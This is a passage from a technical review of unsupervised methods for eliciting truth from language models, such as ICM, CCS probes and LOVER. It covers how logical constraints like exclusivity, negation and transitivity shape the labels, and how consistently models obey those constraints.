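The GSM8K rule allows *at most* one final answer to be correct, which is weaker than requiring exactly one. For ten problems with four different answers each, it leaves 5^10 = 9,765,625 labelings instead of 4^10 = 1,048,576. But it still holds when none of the model's answers is correct, while the exactly-one constraint in LOVER's loss is false in that case.

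For Alpaca, Wen and colleagues state only that "A beats B" and "B beats A" can't both be True. Read literally, this allows both to be False, so labeling every claim False would break no rule. Shrivastava and colleagues require one True and one False, which rules out labeling every claim True or every claim False. On GSM8K, even their version allows every claim to be False, so something other than the rules has to prevent that labeling.

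None of the rules involves transitivity. Each Alpaca request has only two responses, so a cycle can't arise.

The TruthfulQA rule is seriously flawed because it comes from the correct labels. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the dataset gives the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same correct label. Under the rule, all four must be True or all four must be False. If the model labels London False because it is a capital, the other three must be False too. For a question with five answers, some right and some wrong, the rule permits only two of the 32 possible labelings. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that this leak of label information can raise accuracy artificially. The leak also means that ICM's results on TruthfulQA aren't fully unsupervised.

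### What happens without the rules

Wen and colleagues report that ICM's labels are as good as the correct ones for training a model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and better than labels from crowd workers on Alpaca. On the blog posts, ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators scored about 60%. The annotators' labels for the training examples never contradicted one another, as the rule requires, yet only 53.8% were correct, barely better than chance.

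Wen and colleagues tested what the rules contribute by removing them. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA, this rarely happened, and accuracy fell moderately. They write that removing the rules often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but makes the results more variable. They credit mutual predictability with most of ICM's success.

However, the two datasets they discuss are poor tests of exclusivity among answers. The TruthfulQA rule contains information about the correct labels, and Alpaca only has pairs. They don't discuss GSM8K, whose rule is closest to the exactly-one constraint, or try replacing the rules with a simpler safeguard, such as requiring half the labels to be True. The Alpaca result shows that something has to prevent a uniform labeling, but it needn't be a logical rule. Similarly, the exactly-one term in LOVER may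 only have served as normalisation.

Another of their experiments seems to support mutual predictability. They changed some of ICM's labels at random while keeping the overall accuracy the same, and models that used the changed labels as examples did worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found a similar drop of about eight points when predicting the survey answers of national and political groups. But random changes can also create contradictions, such as two incompatible answers both marked True, so neither experiment separates predictability from logical consistency. A clearer test would change whole groups of labels without breaking any rule.

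### Simpler methods with the same rules

Shrivastava and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which part of ICM matters. They tested methods that need less compute and use some of ICM's components, but don't optimise mutual predictability directly. One is bootstrapping, in which the model labels some claims, then is given those labels as examples when it labels others. Another is enforcing the logical rules on the model's predictions. On GSM8K, for instance, they mark the highest-scoring solution and all others with the same final answer as True, and the rest as False. If the model rates every solution as more likely wrong than right, they mark all of them False.

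Combining bootstrapping with the rules closed 83% to 100% of the gap between asking the model without examples and showing it many correctly labeled ones. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Even examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap in the prompting tests. Much of the improvement therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

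Enforcing the rules on predictions made without examples, then fine-tuning on the results, almost matched correct labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. This doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the fine-tuning also involved a feedback loop. The model labeled 512 claims, was trained on those labels, and then labeled the next batch. Labeling all the claims once, before any training, worked significantly worse. Applying the rules directly to the model's predictions, with no further training, also raised accuracy, which is better evidence that they do more than prevent collapse. On Alpaca, a simple reason is that the rules cancel a general bias towards one label. Suppose the model gives "A beats B" a 70% chance and "B beats A" a 60% chance. Labeled separately, both claims would be True, although one must be wrong. Under the rule, only the more probable claim, "A beats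 B", is labeled True. CCS gets the same benefit from comparing p⁺ with p⁻.

Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping could still raise mutual predictability indirectly, since the model predicts each new label from earlier ones. Their results therefore show that ICM's compute-intensive search is mostly unnecessary on these datasets, but not that predictability is irrelevant. In the comments on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up work became more sceptical that mutual predictability matters much, and another who tried to replicate ICM also found that consistency mattered more.

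When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code for the original ICM algorithm, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 claims. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Without correct labels, nobody would know when to stop the search. Their comparisons with ICM therefore use the published numbers, which came from a slightly worse prompt format.

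The simple methods also have limits. When the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, accuracy from correct labels rose by about ten points, while accuracy from the unsupervised methods mostly stayed about the same or fell to 50–55%. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, and it was among the methods that failed on data with prominent distractors.

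### Accuracy where the rules hardly apply

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* gives some evidence on the other side. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with each of the four models tested.

Alizadeh and colleagues didn't deliberately vary the logical constraints, but their sampling probably removed most of them. Norm Bank pairs some claims with their opposites, and they drew 2,024 claims at random. Even if every claim in the collection had a partner, only about one complete pair would be expected in the sample. Unless they linked the claims in some other way, which they don't describe, ICM reached this accuracy with almost no logical constraints, so the model's predictions, improved by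 examples, must have been enough.

Their other main result is harder to interpret. On statements that people of various identities have (or should have) certain human rights, ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for chat models. An error here means failing to affirm a right, so labeling every statement True would give a perfect score, and mutual predictability favours uniform labeling of this kind.

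### Hard constraints and soft penalties

In principle, a search over labels can enforce a rule completely by excluding every labeling that breaks it. This makes richer constraints easier to add. For exactly-one, there are no sigmoids to saturate, no two-way ties between options, and no need to choose among different losses. Transitivity would be just as simple to add, by allowing only the labelings that correspond to an order.

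The repair still has to choose which consistent labeling to keep. For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues use a faster version that finds the model's most confident label in each group and changes any others that conflict with it. This works if that label is True, since every competing answer must then be False. But if the most confident label is "41 is False", both "42" and "32" can be labeled True without conflicting with it. As printed, the procedure checks each claim only against the most confident one, so both answers could stay labeled True even though they contradict each other.

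A search that permits only consistent labelings also can't show whether the model's beliefs are consistent, because it returns a consistent labeling either way. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss to several logically related statements, with a term that measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. If no probe can make that distance small, the model may not have consistent beliefs about those statements.

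Fixed labels are another kind of hard constraint. Mahbub and colleagues ran ICM, asked for the correct answer to the question the model was least certain about, and ran the search again with that label fixed. They did this once in each of four splits of the data. For Nigeria, the country where ICM had done worst, accuracy was 70% with questions chosen this way and 42% with questions chosen at random. These figures come from one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, one known answer can decide between labelings that satisfy the logical rules equally well, much as one known pair decides the direction of a ranking.

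The most direct comparison with probes combines the two approaches. The researcher mentoring the follow-up work searched for consistent labels that a linear probe, rather than the model itself, could predict, training the probe on part of the data and testing it on the rest. On activations from Llama 2 13B, this did as well on most of the usual datasets as a probe trained with labels. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that it did only about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods favour directions that leave a wide margin between true and false, which CCS does through its confidence term. On easy yes-no data, enforcing negation strictly seems to work little better than enforcing it through a loss.

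### What the labels represent

ICM doesn't assume that truth lies along one direction, so it could succeed where every linear probe fails. But it still needs the model to readily use the intended concept. In the test with poems about the sun, the correct labels, which ranked "sun" poems higher, obeyed the rule that A can't beat B while B beats A, but ICM did no better than chance at finding them. Either other labelings were more predictable to the model, or the search never reached the right one. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the concept not being salient.

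ICM finds correct answers to mathematics problems, but it also finds what Democrats or Republicans think, depending on whom the prompt describes. Mahbub and colleagues ran a separate search for each political affiliation in a set of US survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the groups' answers with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples had correct labels. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. Their argument was speculative for probes, but this result makes it more plausible. If a prompt leaves it unclear whose view to take, neither the rules nor mutual predictability would single out the truth.

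ICM also doesn't show where a model represents truth in its activations, or whether it does. One could train an ordinary probe on ICM's labels to look for a truth direction, but its training data would include ICM's mistakes. Because the labels come from the model's output probabilities, ICM may also miss the cases that motivated CCS, in which the activations contain a correct answer that the output doesn't show.

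## Whether models' own judgments are exclusive and transitive

Probes and label searches both rely on a constraint, which helps find what a model represents as true only if those representations roughly obey it. If a model treats two answers to one question as true, a probe that follows the model's judgments will have a higher loss than one that follows something that picks out exactly one answer, such as which answer Alice prefers. Researchers can measure how well a model obeys each constraint without training a probe, and most do so using the model's outputs.

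### Several constraints, the same models

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They took facts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of categories, and YAGO, a database that covers named things such as people and places. Templates turned the facts into sentences like "A Golden Retriever is a dog", and the databases determined which sentences constrain one another. Neighbouring categories, such as mammals and reptiles, can't both apply to one animal. Another language model then removed items that were ungrammatical, ambiguous, obscure or false. The last step kept only items with single-token answers, leaving between 307 and 975 items per constraint, depending on the model family.

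The researchers gave the models each sentence without its last word and recorded the probability of that word, rather than asking the models questions. Even a true completion may have a low probability because many words could follow, so the researchers multiplied the word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible next words.

A model passes an item if labeling each sentence true independently, with the probability the model gives it, would satisfy the constraint more often than labeling by fair coin tosses. When exactly one of two sentences should be true and their probabilities are a and b, the chance of satisfying the constraint is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Fair coins would satisfy it half the time, so the model passes if and only if one probability is above one half and the other is below. The table gives the share of items that models failed.

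| Constraint | Example | Fair coins satisfy it | Average failure rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "is a dog", "is not a dog" | 50% | 80% | 77–84% |
| Exclusive categories | "is a mammal", "is a reptile" | 50% | 40% | 32–51% |
| Exclusive places | "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Germany" | 50% | 81% | 69–91% |
| Implication | If it is a dog, it is a mammal | 75% | 35% | 17–55% |
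| Transitivity | If it is a dog and every dog is a mammal, it is a mammal | 87.5% | 43% | 19–65% |

The first three rows are comparable because they use the same pass mark. Every model failed more often on negation than on exclusive categories, so exclusivity is not always the harder constraint. Exclusive places were about as hard as negation.

However, the result for places depends heavily on the way the probabilities are adjusted. Richardson and colleagues also tried an adjustment that raises all the probabilities further. With it, the average failure rate fell from 81% to 46% for places but rose from 80% to 87% for negation. Many of the failures on places must therefore have come from two probabilities that were both too low, as happens when a model gives most of the probability to continuing a sentence about Paris with something other than a country. For negation, the rise suggests that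 the model often gave the same word a fairly high probability with and without "not".

The cutoff is fragile, as the paper's own example shows. A small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". The paper reports adjusted values of 0.58 and 0.001, which would pass, but its printed formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002, which would fail.

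CCS also requires less of a model than this test does, since a model that handles the word "not" badly could still represent "Yes" and "No" as opposite answers to a question.

### Why larger models failed more often

On implication and transitivity, larger models mostly did worse than smaller ones. The pass marks for these constraints explain part of the pattern. A model fails a transitivity item only if

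p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) ≥ 1/8

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the premises and p₃ is that of the conclusion. A model that gives every sentence a probability of 0.4 passes, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. Knowing the premises makes the test harder.

The conclusions also contain broader words, to which larger models tend to assign lower probabilities. For "Satsuma is a type of", the smallest Gemma model gave "mandarin" an adjusted probability of 0.03 and "fruit" 0.76, while the largest gave them 0.62 and 0.12. The larger model has learned the more informative completion, but these figures don't suggest that it would judge "a satsuma is a fruit" to be false. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

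This form of transitivity concerns membership of categories, so it doesn't test whether a model can order a list.

### Probabilities over exclusive answers

Asking a model about each answer separately gives a more direct test of the exactly-one constraint. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models one option at a time from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, and asked how confident each model was that the option was correct. The four confidences always added up to more than 100%, with totals from about 198% to 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer and from about 135% to 243% when it appeared as a user's answer.

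A fixed tendency to agree would produce totals above 100%, but the total also depends on who seems to have proposed the answer, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured negation and exclusivity on the same items. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" for the relation between two sentences. They asked whether each label was correct, whether it was incorrect, and which of the three applied. Every question stated that exactly one label applied.

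| System | Average sum for three labels | Average error, exclusivity | Average error, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.14 | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of first word | 0.71 | 0.319 | 0.293 |

The error is how far the sum of the answers is from one. Both systems have a larger error for exclusivity than for negation, but the exclusivity sum has three answers and the negation sum has two. Per answer, Jev's error is still larger for exclusivity (0.047, versus 0.032 for negation), but Qwen's is larger for negation (0.147, versus 0.106 for exclusivity). Li and colleagues trace Jev's excess to a single bias, a tendency to say yes to statements about individual labels, which enters the exclusivity sum three times.

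They also report how often a label and its negation were both above or both below one half, the failure Richardson and colleagues counted. The rate was 7% for Jev and 42% for Qwen, far below the 77% to 84% for base models completing sentences, so it depends on both the model and how it is asked.

Grouping the answers differently causes similar problems. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities for broad categories with the sums of its probabilities for the narrower labels inside them. On average, 22% to 35% of the probability would have to move to make the two agree, depending on the dataset. For Laya, a smaller open model, the range was 42% to 69%. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), a model that answers questions about images gave merged options such as "A or B" a probability 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of the probabilities it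 gave their parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option was at least 5 points less probable than one of its parts.

Showing a model all the options at once and asking it to choose one hides these errors, because the probabilities then sum to one by construction. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) makes this point about prompts that list all candidate answers.

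Passing such tests doesn't show knowledge either. *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark for these consistency rules, confirms that a system that gives every option the same probability scores high on coherence but only at chance on accuracy. Such a system is inconsistent only when the number of options changes. If one of four options is split in two, each of the five gets 0.2, so the two halves together get 0.4, while the original option got 0.25.

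### Circular verdicts

For rankings, the closest measurements come from studies of language models that judge other models' responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models at a time and had a judge compare their responses in pairs for each instruction in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted how often the verdicts broke transitivity.

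| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best one clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If no comparison ended in a tie, coin tosses would produce a circle in 25% of groups of three, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more transitive than chance. On more than 96% of the instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the two responses swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo did much better, but a 4% rate still produces many circles in a long list. Ten items contain 120 groups of three, so about five would be circular.

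GPT-4-Turbo also gave circular verdicts on instructions where swapping the responses changed nothing, so position isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of position but produced more circular verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the same for pairwise comparisons, even though reasoning made the verdicts more accurate. Because a judge can become less transitive as it becomes more accurate, transitivity is a doubtful guide to accuracy.

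When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among twenty models. Averaging hides errors on individual items, much as counting wins does for a pairwise ranking probe.

These judges assess quality, which may have no single order, unlike the areas of countries. One response can be more accurate, a second clearer and a third more complete, so each beats another on a different point. Prompts also produced unreliable rankings of facts in the CCR experiments, but none of these studies reports how often verdicts are circular for facts with a known order.

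### Outputs and activations

All the failure rates above come from models' outputs (word probabilities, confidence ratings or choices between responses). A probe reads activations, which may be more or less consistent than outputs.

The method used to read a model's answers can itself create inconsistency. Li and colleagues read Qwen's answers in two ways, first from the probability of the word "yes" and then by asking the model to write down a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the average sum was 0.74 with the first method and 1.05 with the second. At least one of these methods must add a bias, so neither sum is a safe estimate of how consistent the activations are. Joy likewise cautions that conclusions about internal beliefs would need further evidence.

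Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained truth probes on the activations of Llama 2 and OLMo models and checked how the probes' outputs for a statement changed when other sentences came before it. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should make "The children are wet" more probable.

On school science questions, one probe trained with labels on Llama 2 7B gave correct answers an average probability of 0.50 without supporting facts and 0.78 with them. For incorrect answers, relevant facts lowered the average from 0.50 to 0.24. But replacing the relevant facts with random characters moved the probe's output 1.04 times as far as the facts did, and replacing them with unrelated facts moved it 0.90 times as far. Training the probe on texts that included relevant facts reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58, which is still a large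 effect for text that should have none.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of a supporting fact along the truth direction, which changed the probabilities of statements that depended on that fact by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play a part in the model's inferences, so inconsistencies along it could affect the model's later conclusions.

Their consistency scores measure stability across contexts and don't cover exclusivity or the order of a list. They also can't reveal violations of negation, because each probe's output is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, as in CCS, which forces the outputs for a statement and its negation to sum to one. To test the constraints on activations, one could train a probe on labeled individual statements, with no constraint between them, then count how many options per question it marks as true on new questions,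 or how often its separate comparisons form cycles. None of the studies above does this.

The dependence on context matters most when each answer comes with its own text. In LOVER, the probe reads each answer after the reasoning that led to it. Its scores for "12" and "15" may then reflect how likely each answer is if its own chain of reasoning is sound. Probabilities under different assumptions don't have to sum to one, even for a perfectly consistent model.

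### When the question is at fault

Some violations come from the items themselves. A question may have two defensible answers, such as "bat" and "dolphin" for "Which of these is a mammal?". Credences near (1, 1, 0, 0) are then right, although they sum to 2. If no option is correct, as happens in LOVER when every sampled answer is wrong, the credences should sum to 0. Two items in a ranking may also tie.

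Faulty items can't explain most of the failures in Richardson and colleagues' tests. Two people checked samples of the items that passed the automatic filter. They accepted 95% and 97% of the items for exclusive categories, 96% each for negation, and all of them for transitivity. Acceptance was lowest for places, at 88% and 92%. The samples were small, with about 25 items for places, but a fault rate near 10% is far below a failure rate of 81%.

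Ties are harder to rule out as the cause of the judges' circular verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo gave the most circular verdicts when all three models being compared were close in quality, so their responses may often have been equally good. If forced choices were the main problem, letting the judge declare a tie should have led to fewer circular verdicts, but it led to more.

Checking negation on the same items can help distinguish a bad question from an inconsistent model. Even when two labels are both defensible, "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should have opposite truth values. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's answers violated this rule more on sentences that divided human annotators (a correlation of 0.45), whereas Jev's showed no clear association. Human disagreement therefore marks some items that are hard for a model as well as some with two defensible labels, and removing all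 of them would make the model look more consistent than it is.

### Credences that add up to 1.4

Suppose a model gives four options credences of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and gives their negations 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Each pair sums to one, so a negation probe can reproduce all eight values with no consistency loss. An exactly-one probe can't, because the four options sum to 1.4 instead of one. To avoid that loss, it would have to lower the options' credences by a total of at least 0.4.

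| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's credences | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Subtract 0.1 from each | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Divide each by 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Lower the probe's bias | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Change the bias and enlarge the weights | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first correction is the smallest by squared distance. The last two rows assume that the probe's total before the sigmoid starts as the log-odds of each credence. Lowering the bias by 0.575 then makes the credences sum to one. The confidence term favours the last row, where the weights are 20 times as large and the cutoff lies halfway between A and B. All four corrections keep A first, so the probe's answer doesn't change, but the last one turns a slight preference for A over B into near certainty.

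The probe may also stop tracking the model's credences altogether. Their squared sum-to-one loss is (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16, while an opinion from Alice that names one option has a loss of 0. Under the semantic loss, the credences have a loss of 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.86 for an even split. With the negation constraint alone, the credences' consistency loss would have been no higher than that of Alice's opinion or the even split.

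Whether a correction brings the probe closer to the truth depends on why the sum is 1.4. If the model overrates every option by 0.1, as Jev tends to overrate single labels, subtracting 0.1 from each fixes the error. Rescaling can also help. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that normalising separate ratings gives better-calibrated confidence than asking about all the candidates together. But if A and B are both defensible, the constraint removes a correct judgment about B. And if each credence depends on a different context, no single correction is right for all four.
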